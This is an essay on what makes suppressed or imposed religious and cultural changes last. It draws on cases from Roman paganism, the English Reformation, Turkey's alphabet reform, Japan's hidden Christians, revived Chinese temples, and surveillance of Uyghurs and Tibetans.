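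The emperor Julian, who had given up Christianity, tried to restore the old cults in 361. The next year he went to Apollo's temple near Antioch for the god's festival, expecting a procession, and found one priest, who had brought a goose from home. Antioch was an unusually Christian city, so it may not represent paganism elsewhere. Constantine had gained the eastern provinces only in 324, and state support for the old cults shrank gradually after that. A public cult that relied on this support could apparently lose nearly all its participants within about forty years. Julian died in 363, after less than two years in power, and no later emperor repeated the attempt.

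The church also absorbed customs it could not stop. In 601 Pope Gregory I told missionaries in England to keep the pagan temples, remove the idols and turn the customary slaughter of cattle into a Christian feast. The popular claim that Christmas replaced a festival of the sun god is less certain, because the earliest clear evidence for both on 25 December comes from the same document, compiled in 354.

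Force was more obvious in Saxony, now in northern Germany. Charlemagne, king of the Franks, fought the Saxons from 772 to 804 and made refusing baptism punishable by death. His adviser Alcuin objected that a man can be drawn to faith but not forced into it. Some Saxons returned to the old rites during a revolt in 841, yet a century later a Saxon king, Otto I, was founding bishoprics to convert his Slavic neighbours.

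Iceland's assembly accepted Christianity around the year 1000, while Norway's king was holding Icelanders hostage. The assembly let people go on sacrificing in private for a few years. Lithuania's grand duke accepted baptism in 1386, more than a thousand years after Constantine's conversion, and the baptism of his people began the next year. By then European pagans had almost no fellow believers abroad who could send teachers or offer refuge.

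### What English parishes lost

The English Reformation went back and forth within a single lifetime. Henry VIII broke with Rome in 1534. His son Edward VI made the church Protestant, his daughter Mary I made it Catholic again, and her half-sister Elizabeth I reversed Mary's changes.

| Years | Changes in an ordinary parish |
|---|---|
| 1536–1540 | fewer saints' days, no pilgrimages, few candles before images; every monastery closes |
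| 1547–1548 | images come down; the crown closes chantries, which paid for Masses for the dead |
| 1549–1550 | an English service replaces the Latin Mass; priests may marry; stone altars go |
| 1552–1553 | a more Protestant prayer book; the crown takes plate and vestments |
| 1553–1558 | Mary restores the Mass, the altars and the pope's authority |
| 1559 | Elizabeth restores the English service and fines people who stay away |

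The Tyndale Society's *Reaction to the Sale of Church Goods at the Reformation* lists what a parish might have owned, from banners and hearse cloths to organs and statues. Within about ten years, parishes had sold or destroyed most of the valuables, whitewashed the walls and painted Bible passages on them.

When Mary became queen in July 1553, some priests said Mass again within weeks, before Parliament had made it legal. Churchwardens, the laymen who kept parish accounts, began buying vestments and service books. British History Online's *Introduction* to the accounts of St Martin-in-the-Fields, near London, notes payments for nails and plaster to mend a kitchen that workmen had broken open to reach the altar stone, which somebody had apparently built into the wall.

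These accounts are weaker evidence of belief than they look, because Mary's bishops ordered the repairs and parishes had obeyed Edward's orders almost as promptly. The altar stone is stronger evidence because nobody had told the parish to keep it, though someone may have kept it to use as a kitchen slab.

Christopher Haigh's 1975 book on Lancashire helped to overturn the standard view, held for much of the twentieth century, that Protestantism had spread quickly among people tired of a corrupt church. Bellizzi (2015) quotes the historian Peter Marshall's summary of Haigh's argument that the old church had "very widespread allegiance" and that Protestantism "only ever made a small number of converts". Lancashire was among the most Catholic counties, so it is a poor guide to London or Essex. J. J. Scarisbrick then used wills and churchwardens' accounts from elsewhere to argue that the crown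 had imposed the change, and Eamon Duffy's *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992) became the best-known statement of that view.

Fincham and Tyacke, in *Religious Change and the Laity in England*, doubt that "above" and "below" are the right terms. They suggest that authorities and parishioners worked together, sometimes to push for change and sometimes to reverse it. A story in Duffy's 2003 lecture *The Shock of Change* fits their view. A Yorkshire farmer had helped to buy the timber and bells of Roche Abbey, and in the late 1560s his son asked why he had destroyed the house of monks he thought well of. "I did see all would away," he replied, "and therefore I did as others did." In Kuran's terms, enough of his neighbours had joined the looting to pass his threshold for taking part, so he helped the crown without changing his opinion of monks.

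### Why Elizabeth's long reign mattered

According to Duffy, most people in the church Elizabeth inherited did not yet see the point of the Reformation, and most of its ministers were former Catholic priests. All but one of Mary's bishops lost their posts for refusing the new settlement. Most parish clergy stayed. *Clerical Conformity and the Elizabethan Settlement Revisited* (Marshall and Morgan, 2015) reopened the question of how many truly conformed, which historians still debate.

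Some ministers who stayed in their posts disobeyed, standing at the new communion table as they had at the altar and holding up the bread for people to worship. The government believed that objects could keep the old religion alive. An order of 1559 told clergy to destroy pictures, shrines and candlesticks so that "there remain no memory of the same", and to urge their parishioners to do likewise at home. Ten years later, rebels in the north dug altar stones out of gardens and dunghills and rallied around them.

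Officials responded by replacing the objects too. In the diocese of Norwich, archdeacons handed out communion cups by the dozen so that nobody would use a Mass chalice. The diocese still has 275 cups or covers made in 1567 and 1568, many with the village's name around the rim. Most stained glass stayed because plain glass cost too much.

Edward VI reigned for six years and Mary I for five, too short a time for the people who remembered a different religious order to die out. Elizabeth I reigned for forty-five years. When she died in 1603, someone who had been 15 at Mary's death was 60, and fewer than one in ten people in England were that old. She had nearly died of smallpox in 1562, when a leading claimant to the throne was the Catholic Mary, Queen of Scots. If Elizabeth had died then, her religious settlement might have been as brief as Edward's.

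The new religion also kept ceremonies people cared about. The Prayer Book retained conservative services for marriage, burial and the blessing of women after childbirth, which Duffy thinks was partly a practical way to hold on to ordinary people. A family that disliked the sermons could still bury its dead in the same churchyard with a minister present. Marshall (2017), in *An age of instability, not cosy consensus*, warns against reading this as moderation, because the settlement was "an assertion of Protestant victory". The two views are compatible, since familiar rites could soften a change whose doctrine was uncompromising.

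Protestantism then became part of being English. Mary had burned nearly 300 Protestants, and from 1571 cathedrals had to display John Foxe's illustrated book about them. War with Spain from 1585 made Catholics look like agents of a foreign power, so national feeling worked against Catholicism in England, though it later helped Catholicism in Poland.

Nostalgia for Catholic times lasted into the 1590s. A squire who attended the Protestant church probably compiled a loving description of the old monastic services at Durham, perhaps with help from the cathedral's last surviving monk. A popular saying held that it was a merry world when the Mass was, "for all things then were cheap". Missing the low prices and friendly neighbours of the past did not necessarily mean being ready to restore the pope.

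Committed Catholics survived as a minority of one or two per cent. From 1574, priests trained at a college in Douai, in the Spanish Netherlands, reached them secretly, and gentry families hid the priests. Believers abroad kept English Catholicism alive but could not make it the majority religion again.

### New owners for monastic land

Mary reversed most of what her father and brother had done to the church. The main exception was the closing of the monasteries. The crown had sold much of their land, and many of the buyers were Catholics who sat in her Parliament. In December 1554 the pope's envoy agreed that they could keep it, which helped secure England's return to Rome. Mary refounded only about half a dozen religious houses.

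*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) reports that the gentry grew in importance and farming became more productive in affected parishes after the closures. This supports the idea that the sales created a class with an interest in upholding them. It does not show that those families were more Protestant, since Mary's agreement proved that a landowner could want both the Mass and former abbey land.

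The evidence from Germany comes from much larger datasets. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) starts from the idea that rulers had long given the Catholic Church land, tax exemptions and power in return for its endorsement. Protestant theologians asked for less in return for theirs. They first wanted monastic wealth to go to pastors, schools and the poor, and rulers to get only what was left, but rulers held out for more. In Hesse, 40 per cent of monastic wealth went to the ruler, and by 1565 the income from it made up a seventh of the state's revenue. Lords enriched themselves significantly in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories in the study.

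Cantoni and colleagues traced 3,094 monasteries and counted how many stood within 25 kilometres of each town. By 1600 the number had fallen by more than two-thirds near towns with Protestant rulers, but much less near Catholic towns. Before 1517 the two groups had followed the same trend.

The money also affected careers. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took administrative posts instead of church ones, and students turned from theology to law and the arts. New building shifted from churches to palaces and offices. The career records cover only about a quarter of graduates and stop at 1550. But the pattern also held in territories where the timing of the Reformation depended on an unexpected change of ruler, which makes it less likely that economic conditions caused both the conversions and the shift.

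Each prince, official and lawyer in the new system stood to lose from a return to the old one. Protestant princes formed a military alliance in 1530 partly to protect the church property they had seized. In 1629 the Catholic emperor ordered Protestants to give back church land taken since 1552. The order turned even cautious princes against him, and he suspended it in 1635.

### A new alphabet in Turkey

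Until 1928 people wrote Turkish in Arabic letters, which suit it badly because Turkish has eight vowels and the Arabic alphabet has letters for only three. On 9 August that year Turkey's president, Mustafa Kemal (later Atatürk), presented a Latin alphabet in Istanbul, and parliament adopted it on 1 November. Newspapers had to use it from 1 December and books from 1 January 1929, though officials could take notes in the old letters until June 1930.

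Some advisers had proposed a transition of at least five years, with newspapers printing in both alphabets. Kemal refused, saying that people would read only the half in the old letters.

Turkey could change its alphabet quickly because so few people could read the old one. In the 1927 census, about 1.1 million people out of 13.6 million, or 8 per cent, could read. In January 1929 the government opened "schools of the nation" for adults, and more than a million people enrolled in the first year, about as many as could read the old alphabet. By 1950 about a third of the population could read. Much of that growth came from schooling, which Turkey could have expanded with any alphabet, so it does not measure how much better the new letters were.

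As more people learned to read the new alphabet, the reform became harder to reverse. In 1928 a return to Arabic letters would have inconvenienced almost nobody, but by 1950 it would have made around five million people illiterate.

Because of the change of script, most educated Turks cannot read their great-grandparents' letters or gravestones without special training. The old texts survive, but scholars have transliterated only a small part of the Ottoman archives. From 1932 a state-backed society also replaced Arabic and Persian words with Turkish ones, many newly coined. Kemal's six-day speech of 1927 became so hard to follow that publishers issued it in modern Turkish in the 1960s.

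A change of script can be reversed, though. China's government introduced a Latin alphabet for Uyghur in the 1960s and restored the Arabic one in 1982, when many people who had learned the Arabic script as children were still alive. Azerbaijan, where nearly everyone could read Cyrillic, moved to Latin letters in the decade after 1991. Mass literacy makes such a change harder, but a determined government can still carry it out.

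### What the Turkish state did not remove

Kemal's government also abolished the caliphate, the highest office in Sunni Islam, and closed the religious schools and the lodges of the Sufi orders, Islam's mystical brotherhoods. But it left most mosques open, paid their imams through a government department and never campaigned for atheism. Nearly all Turks still call themselves Muslims, and the Sufi orders continued in private homes.

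The Turkish state imposed a new alphabet and a Turkish call to prayer within four years of each other, but only the alphabet lasted. From 1932 mosques had to give the call in Turkish instead of Arabic. An elected government lifted the ban in June 1950, and the Arabic call returned almost everywhere at once. Everyone over about 25 remembered it, Muslims abroad still used it, and the Turkish version gave worshippers little that they wanted. Nobody's job or education depended on the Turkish call. The same government, elected partly by religious voters, did not change the alphabet.

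### Conditions for lasting change

The table compares the three lasting changes with Soviet atheism. The entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Roman paganism to Christianity | England to Protestantism | Turkish alphabet | Soviet atheism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pressure | centuries | 45 years under Elizabeth, then longer | continuous since 1928 | about 70 years |
| Use of the replacement | rites, charity, hope of an afterlife | familiar rites, in English | reading and jobs | few rites that people wanted |
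| Control of teachers | late | over about a generation | from the start | in schools, but not in homes |
| People with a material stake | clergy and officials | buyers of church land | everyone who learned to read | mainly officials |
| Depth of the old tradition | deep but local, with little doctrine | deep | 8 per cent could read | deep |
| Outside co-believers | fewer each century | many | no other Turkish state used the old letters for long | many |

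The Soviet state controlled the schools and ruled for longer than Elizabeth I, so duration alone cannot explain why England stayed Protestant while Russians readily called themselves Orthodox again. Duration matters because, over time, a suppressed religion loses the people who can pass it on. A grandmother in a Soviet flat could keep teaching the faith, whereas an English parish lost its last Mass priest.

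The largest difference was that Elizabeth's church married, baptised and buried everybody, while the Soviet substitutes for christenings and religious funerals never satisfied most families. The Soviet state also kept the church buildings it took, so its successors could return them after 1991 without evicting thousands of private owners, although museums and other tenants sometimes resisted. Officials whose careers rested on scientific atheism lost their stake in it when the Party fell.

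Believers from outside the country mattered less in England than in the Soviet Union. In England they helped a minority survive, while the Soviet Union gained thousands of working churches, with their priests and congregations, when it annexed territory around the Second World War.

None of these conditions is strictly necessary. Unbelief lasted in East Germany after only forty years, without private owners of church land. Historians also draw up all such lists from a handful of cases whose outcomes they already know.

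The cases also differ in whether the state ever removed the pressure to conform. Christian rulers in Europe never stopped favouring Christianity long enough to show whether paganism would return. Britain lifted most penalties on Catholics between 1778 and 1829, but the Catholic growth that followed came largely from Irish immigration, not from English families returning to Catholicism. By then the Church of England had been the parish church for more than two centuries, and the penalties were no longer what kept people in it.

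## Restored or reinvented traditions

The number of Catholics in England recovered in the nineteenth century, but few families that had been Catholic before the Reformation returned to the faith. Other revivals are also hard to judge, because a tradition can return with new people, new rites or a new purpose.

### Invented tradition

*The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger, 1983) defines invented traditions as rituals and symbols that teach values by repetition and imply a "largely factitious" link with the past. The British monarch's Christmas broadcast, which began in 1932, is one example. Invented traditions often use old material. Nineteenth-century Swiss nationalists took up folk songs and shooting contests, and schoolmasters wrote patriotic songs in the same style. English people stopped composing folk carols in the seventeenth century, and middle-class collectors later revived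 them for churches and women's institutes. By this definition, the revived singing of old carols such as "God Rest Ye Merry, Gentlemen" is a new tradition.

In his introduction to *The Invention of Tradition*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm distinguished tradition from custom, which can change as long as the change seems to fit precedent. What judges do, for example, is custom, while their wigs and robes are tradition. He also argued that a movement to revive a tradition is a sign that the tradition has broken, because people whose old ways are alive have no need to revive them. By that standard, almost every tradition revived after a ban is an invented one.

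The anthropologists Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin, who had studied Quebec and Hawaii, argued in 1984 that nobody can sort traditions into genuine and invented ones. In their view, each generation decides what to call traditional and reinterprets it, so no core passes down unchanged.

In *Secret, Powerful, and the Stuff of Legends*, Plant finds problems with both positions. Hobsbawm's distinction depends on historical records, which only go back so far, and observers can see what people do but not what they believe. Handler and Linnekin avoid these problems, but the two places they chose suited their argument because claims to nationhood there already depended on tradition. If all tradition is equally constructed, there is also no way to distinguish between a Daoist priest who learned a rite from his father and one who worked it out from a borrowed manuscript, and that difference shows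 how much knowledge a ban destroyed.

### A test in four parts

A more useful approach is to ask how much of a tradition came back. Four things can be checked separately:

- **People:** do the same people practise it, or did an unbroken line of teachers pass it on?
- **Forms:** are the words, gestures, objects and dates the same?
- **Meaning:** do participants understand it in the same way?
- **Place in social life:** does it bring the same people together, on the same occasions, for the same purposes?

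Meaning is the hardest part to check, because researchers can interview people today but rarely have comparable interviews from before the ban. The potlatch does well on the first two parts, since Mungo Martin had learned its songs and carving before the arrests.

A restored tradition should be compared with its form just before the ban. Adam Chau, who studied the Black Dragon King's temple, warned that talk of invention can make people imagine that Chinese religion before Mao was more coherent and authentic than it was. Traditions also change without a ban, so a change of form does not prove that a state caused it. Quebec's Catholics, for example, heard Mass in Latin in 1960 and in French by 1970 because Rome had changed the rules.

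### Japan's hidden Christians

Jesuit missionaries converted many people in western Japan in the sixteenth century, some under compulsion. On Ikitsuki, an island off Kyushu, a local lord forced the residents to become Christians, turned Buddhist temples into churches and burned the statues, according to *The Hidden Christians of Ikitsukishima*. Japan's rulers banned Christianity and expelled the missionaries in 1614, and killed thousands of believers over the following decades.

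The surviving Christians registered as Buddhists or as parishioners of Shinto shrines and worshipped in secret without priests. Japan's tourism ministry, MLIT, describes three lay offices that replaced the clergy. One man kept the sacred images and led ceremonies, a second performed baptisms, and a third assisted and kept the accounts. Households took turns hiding the images.

In March 1865, about a dozen hidden Christians revealed themselves to a French priest in Nagasaki, and others then made contact. MLIT's *The Hidden Christians Rejoin the Catholic Faith* recounts that leaders on the Kamigotō Islands asked for a missionary to visit, and that the believers of one small island, Kashiragashima, were among those who rejoined the Catholic Church. The government lifted the ban on Christianity in 1873. From the mid-1880s the returning Catholics built wooden churches in their villages, some of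 them where martyrs had died, according to the heritage site kirishitan.jp.

About half of the hidden Christians rejoined the Catholic Church, though almost nobody on Ikitsuki did. Those who rejoined and those who did not kept different parts of the same tradition. According to the Altoona Mirror's *'A huge loss'* (2025), many refused because the priests would not recognize them as Christians unless they were rebaptized and gave up their ancestors' Buddhist altars.

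| | Rejoined the Catholic Church | Stayed apart on Ikitsuki |
|---|---|---|
| People | same families, new teachers | same families, taught by their elders |
| Forms | replaced by those of the nineteenth-century Church | some chants close to the sixteenth-century originals |
| Meaning | Catholic doctrine, taught by priests | now largely a duty to ancestors |
| Place in social life | open parish worship | rites in homes and among neighbours |

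The best evidence that the old forms survived is a chant the islanders call "Gururiyōza". The musicologist Minagawa Tatsuo matched its words and tune to "O gloriosa Domina", a hymn to Mary in a score published in Spain in 1553. The Latin *excelsa super sidera* ("high above the stars") had become *ikisensa sunderashīdera*. Nakazono Shigeo, who directs the island's museum, argues that believers kept the rites intact because, without missionaries, they did not know what they were allowed to change.

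Murakami Shigeyoshi's encyclopedia of Japanese religion (1988) took the opposite view, that isolation led hidden Christians away from Catholic teaching and practice and towards local religion. Both accounts may be right, since people can keep a chant after losing the doctrine behind it. A single match also doesn't show how well the thirty or so prayers in a full recital were preserved, especially since a tune makes words easier to remember. Practice varied by place too. According to Japan Past & Present's *Japan's Hidden Christians*, the researcher Tagita suggested that the prayers on the Gotō Islands commonly did not come from Christianity at all.

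The meaning of the chants has changed more than the chants themselves. Tanimoto Masatsugu, a farmer in his late sixties, is the youngest of four men in his community who can recite the prayers. He mostly follows the Japanese passages but has memorized the Latin without understanding it. "I'm not a Christian," he told a reporter, explaining that the prayers ask his ancestors for protection. Praying to his ancestors is a stronger sign of change than not understanding the Latin, since few Spanish farmers in 1553 understood it either. His account is not evidence of what believers thought in 1865, when some of them recognized the French priest's religion as their own.

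Ikitsuki's rites survived more than two centuries of persecution but have nearly died out within one lifetime, under religious freedom. In 1954, just under 90 per cent of the island's 11,000 people were believers. By 2017 there were fewer than 300, and there now seem to be under 200. Associated Press (2025) reports that nobody has been baptised since 1994. Believers preserved the forms exactly, but the occasions for using them disappeared as young people left for work, families stopped holding funerals at home, and the farming community that shared the rites broke up. The religion also has no professional clergy to teach it or adapt it.

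The gap between the two groups may be narrowing. *The Future of Hidden Christian Heritage as Hybrid*, based on interviews from the Gotō Islands between 2020 and 2025, describes hidden Christian and Catholic cultural life there as growing closer.

### Recycled rituals and temples for tourists

In Japan the people stayed the same while the meaning shifted. The anthropologist Helen Siu saw the meaning shift faster in the Pearl River Delta in southern China. Families there held elaborate weddings and funerals again in the 1980s, but Mao's campaigns had broken the lineages and temple communities that once organized them. People used what they remembered to show their standing in a new economy. Siu called these rituals recycled and wrote in 1990 that their symbols now served "to create new meanings". By the four-part test, many of the people and some of the forms had come back, but the meaning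 and the social setting had changed.

New temples built for visitors have even less continuity. According to Hinduism Today (2006), Graeme Lang and Lars Ragvald studied Buddhist, Daoist and folk temples in China and found that many were meant to attract tourists and investors. Some failed badly because the crowds never came. Managers added features to win over local people, and a few merged two gods into one. Entrepreneurs ran temples more successfully than people with a religious background. This supports the idea that temples compete like firms, at least for temples that start without worshippers.

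*The Flowing of the Sacred Space* (2023), a study based on fieldwork in Henan and Shandong provinces, describes a 108-metre Buddha that a company sponsored to promote tourism. The statue reportedly cost 280 million yuan, and tickets cost 140 yuan. Income in 2005 was about 5 million yuan. At that rate, recovering the cost would take about 56 years, even with no running costs. People from the county where the researcher worked rarely go. They prefer temples whose gods have a reputation for answering prayers, which is hard for a developer to create.

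### When the clergy come back

Returning clergy can also change the practices laypeople kept. In one Henan village, the temple became a school in the 1970s, and a registered Buddhist monk later took it over. He considered incense-burning superstitious and refused to install a burner. Worshippers lit incense anyway, until the smoke blackened the back wall, and he eventually gave in "to make the masses happy".

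Russian priests and laypeople have disagreed over when and how to visit graves. During Soviet rule, many families without an open church visited their dead on Easter Sunday, bringing dyed eggs, Easter cake and often vodka. After the parishes reopened, priests explained that Easter was a day of joy and that the Church remembered the dead nine days later, at a feast called Radonitsa. They also asked people not to leave food and drink on the graves. Many Russians still go on Easter Sunday.

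Priests usually blame the custom of visiting graves at Easter on Soviet church closures, but ethnographers recorded villagers doing this before the revolution. The grandmothers who kept it up may therefore have preserved an old custom that the clergy had never liked. Both the restored church and the surviving custom would then be authentic, though they conflict.

This disagreement did not split Russian believers the way the Catholic priests' demands split believers in Japan. The Orthodox Church could accept a grandmother's baptism, which a priest then completed by anointing the person with holy oil, so Russians could join a parish without rejecting what their families had done. Grandmothers also had no religious office to lose, whereas the lay leaders on Ikitsuki would have lost theirs by rejoining the Catholic Church.

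### What the label can cost

A reinvented rite can serve its community well. Fan and Chen report that Chinese villagers are reinventing and celebrating rituals long thought lost, and those who attend may care little whether a priest shortened the liturgy. For anyone measuring the effects of a ban, however, the shortened liturgy shows that knowledge was lost, and even an accurate count of China's rebuilt temples would not measure that loss.

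Calling a tradition invented can do harm outside universities. When the anthropologist Allan Hanson wrote about Māori oral tradition, a New Zealand newspaper ran the headline "US Expert Says Maori Culture Invented". According to Johnson (2008), Linnekin left the University of Hawai'i after disputes over invented tradition in which some Hawaiian scholars had criticized her.

Canadian judges decide some Indigenous claims partly on how old a practice is. In 1991 a judge in British Columbia disallowed the oral histories of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en as evidence, a decision that the Supreme Court overturned in 1997. In 1996 the Supreme Court assessed a woman's claimed right to sell fish by asking whether such trade had been part of her people's culture before Europeans arrived. Plant calls that cut-off arbitrary.

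Using the four-part test to decide legal rights would be unfair. It gives the lowest marks to the traditions that governments suppressed most thoroughly, so a state could use the damage it had done as a reason to refuse a claim.

### Heritage status

Governments can also choose which traditions return by deciding which ones count as heritage. In China, this status protects folk temples that cannot register as religious sites. *The Flowing of the Sacred Space* describes a temple to the black dragon in Qingdao, Shandong, that became secure after officials listed the god's legend as intangible cultural heritage. Signs there ban all religious activity and warn of a 5,000 yuan fine for burning incense, and someone has blocked the incense burner with a steaming rack.

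The nearby temple of Lady Chen has been a protected relic since 2001, and the city listed her legend in 2018. But it is not a legal place of worship, and it stopped holding festivals after the authorities relocated the villages around it. In both cases the state protected the building and the story but not the worship. The temples have recovered well in their visible forms, but badly in their meaning and their place in social life.

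Heritage status has a different effect where the state does not restrict worship. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, listed the hidden Christian sites of the Nagasaki region in 2018. Kasuga, one of the listed villages, had held its last organized rite twenty years earlier. Residents there now tell visitors about their history. On Ikitsuki, the museum is digitizing about 400 videotapes of the rites. People reviving the rites in the future could recover many of the forms from the tapes, much as Minagawa used the Spanish score, but they would have to find their own teachers.

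Two festivals in Qingdao suggest that official recognition cannot replace worshippers. Both are on the same district heritage list and lost their temples. The Longquan festival began in 1828 in honour of Guandi, the god of loyalty. Red Guards or local activists destroyed his temple in 1966, and the local government later revived the festival without him, as a trade fair with folklore displays. It did well for years, but nobody has organized it since 2013, after the village became part of the city. At Mount Guolao, tens of thousands of people still climb a 39-metre hill on the night before the official festival to burn incense at a stone pillar where they believe the god worked miracles.

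## Digital surveillance of religion in Xinjiang and Tibet

The pilgrims at Mount Guolao have no temple, but they can still climb their hill at night and burn incense. In Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, the police would probably learn of such a journey, because they track people's phones, cars and identity cards. Most of China's 12 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, live in the region.

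In May 2014 the government began its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in Xinjiang. The campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet for the Communist Party, took over the region in 2016. From 2017 the authorities sent perhaps a million people, mostly Uyghurs, to "political education" camps without trial.

### From data to detention

Officials in Xinjiang use a phone app connected to a police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes a November 2017 version of the app, which a Berlin security company reverse-engineered. The researchers could not log in or reach the central computers, so they know much more about the app's instructions to officials than about how the database processed the officials' answers.

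Much of the data collection is automatic. Cameras, some with facial recognition, monitor streets and checkpoints. Gates at some checkpoints secretly record the identifying numbers of people's phones. Drivers must swipe an identity card to buy petrol, and the platform also draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials add information that these systems do not collect, such as a person's blood type and religious status.

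Simple rules then pick people out. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, for example, an official must find out why. The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Five of them directly concern religion or religious teachers:

- unofficial imams
- people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission
- people who share "Wahhabism", an ultra-conservative form of Islam
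- followers of six particular scholars and intellectuals
- people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm"

Most of the other rules are not about religion. They flag people who seldom use their front door, use too much electricity or have stopped using a smartphone. But several of them would catch a believer who was trying to avoid attention.

Finally, the platform sends an official a "mission" with a form to complete. When a checkpoint recognizes someone on a list, the instruction may be to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them at once. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall after his release from detention. Police advised him to stay away from public places and said that the list changed every day. The app also scores officials on the tasks they complete, and the authorities have detained officials for disloyalty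 during the campaign, so officials have reason not to overlook anyone.

### Searching phones

Police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, made residents install an app that compared the files on their phones with a list of about 50,000 forbidden ones. The app matched digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so it could detect exact copies but not a new recording of the same prayer.

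Human Rights Watch's *China phone search program tramples Uyghur rights* (2023) analyses leaked results of phone searches over nine months in 2017 and 2018. An app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times and found forbidden files on about 1,400 of them. Of the roughly 1,000 different files it found, 57 per cent were common religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Qur'an.

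That percentage is a share of files, and only 12 per cent of the flagged phones, about 170, held common religious material, while 42 per cent held violent or gruesome material. The search therefore directly exposed very few believers, perhaps because most people had already deleted anything risky. Residents told researchers they did not know which content was illegal, which would encourage them to delete more than the list covered.

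A former detainee told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old man who had sent his daughter a recording of an Islamic teaching, which she passed to a friend. The father received a six-year prison sentence and the daughter received three years.

### The leaked police files

Several leaks connect these tools to detentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture supports the claim that a data program helped select them. About a tenth were detained because they or a relative had downloaded or shared forbidden files.

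A spreadsheet from Karakax county gives reasons for interning 311 people, including praying, attending a mosque and growing a beard, as reported in The New Arab's *China's appalling and systematic mistreatment of Uighurs exposed in new Xinjiang leak*. Officials compiled dossiers on each detainee's relatives, community and religious background, and gave the family's record more weight than the detainee's own behaviour when deciding on release. The spreadsheet has no date, stamp or signature, but reporters checked it against other documents and interviews with former residents, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Leaked data shows China's Uighurs detained due to religion* (2020). It covers too few people to show how common each reason was.

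The scale of detention is clearer in files that a hacker took from police computers in two counties. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, calculates that 12.3 to 12.7 per cent of non-Han adults in Konasheher, one of the two counties, were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2018. The files cover almost everyone in the county, but the rate may have differed elsewhere in Xinjiang. Adrian Zenz works for an anti-communist foundation in Washington and concedes that someone could plant false documents to discredit research. But the files include thousands of photographs, and a group of news organizations checked them independently.

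AsiaNews' *The lies of the Chinese police in Xinjiang* mentions people punished during the campaign for having studied Islamic texts at school age, in some cases decades earlier. Parents could infer from such cases that a child taught to pray now could be imprisoned for it as an adult.

### Why the home no longer protects religion

In Xinjiang the state sends officials into homes to observe family life, including the religious teaching by grandmothers that Soviet officials rarely saw. Since 2014 it has assigned 200,000 officials to visit households. A further campaign, "Becoming Family", has required officials to stay regularly in Muslim homes since October 2016, and Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. During these stays, officials can notice whether anyone prays, fasts or avoids pork, and they enter information about the family into apps. The Intercept also mentions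 reports of cameras inside private homes.

Neighbours also report one another. Urumqi police received more than 400,000 reports through another app between April 2017 and April 2019, about 550 a day in a city of 3.5 million. The Xinjiang Documentation Project, a Canadian university archive, holds some of them.

Guilt by association may matter even more than observation. A retired grandmother in the Soviet Union risked little by teaching religion, but in Xinjiang a grandmother's prayers could be held against her son. In Bisin and Verdier's model, this means the cost of teaching is high for every member of the family, so a household cannot avoid it by leaving religion to the grandmother. Old age offers little protection either, since Zenz found a 77-year-old among those in re-education.

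The law also restricts religious teaching. Xinjiang's religious regulations, revised in 2014, bar minors from religious activities, and rules from 2016 invited the public to report parents who drew their children into them. Uyghurs have gone to prison for teaching Islam on the messaging app WeChat, according to media reports cited in ICIJ's *How China targets Uighurs one by one for using a mobile app*.

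The New York Times reported in 2019, citing a government planning document, that nearly half a million children in Xinjiang were at boarding schools. Some had parents in detention and others came from villages too small for a school, but the total does not separate the two groups.

### Counting mosques by satellite

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives money from Australia's defence department, estimates in *Cultural erasure* (2020) that government policies had destroyed or damaged about 16,000 mosques in Xinjiang, mostly since 2017. About 8,500 of these were completely destroyed. Damage includes the removal of domes and minarets.

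The researchers mapped more than 900 mosques and other sacred sites and compared satellite images from before and after 2017. They applied the rates of damage and destruction they found to the whole region. China's government says Xinjiang has more than 24,000 mosques. If 8,500 of them were demolished, about 15,500 would still be standing, roughly half of them undamaged.

The estimate is accurate only if the mapped mosques resemble the rest. A random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the sites researchers can locate on a map are seldom random. Damage was greater outside Urumqi and Kashgar, so a sample with too many city mosques would understate the losses. Satellite images also cannot show whether anyone still prays in an undamaged building. The exact total is uncertain, but Beijing's claim that it protects Xinjiang's mosques could be right only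 if the error were very large.

### Beijing's explanation

The Chinese government says its policies in Xinjiang fight terrorism, separatism and extremism and reduce poverty, and it calls the camps vocational training centres. Violence did occur, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014. In a March 2019 policy paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014.

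That number is far smaller than the number of people in the camps. Little of the police app concerns violence either, although its 36 types of people include those who know how to make explosives. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on only one of its pages. Chinese law defines extremism broadly enough to cover "abnormal" beards and some religious names for babies. Under this definition, the government can describe the suppression of ordinary Islam as counter-terrorism without contradicting itself.

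### Monasteries and schools in Tibet

About six million Tibetans live in China, most of them Buddhists. After protests spread across the Tibetan plateau in 2008, the government increased surveillance and police recruitment there. The street-corner police stations that Chen Quanguo built across Xinjiang followed a model he had used in Tibet.

The state watches Tibetan religion mainly through the monasteries. From 2011 it placed committees of officials inside monasteries in the Tibet Autonomous Region, which monks had previously run under looser supervision. The committees control finances, admissions and travel, and lead political classes. Visitors and exile groups also report cameras in and around the larger monasteries. Police inspect Tibetans' phones, but Human Rights Watch thinks they were searching them by hand, without the automatic matching used in Urumqi.

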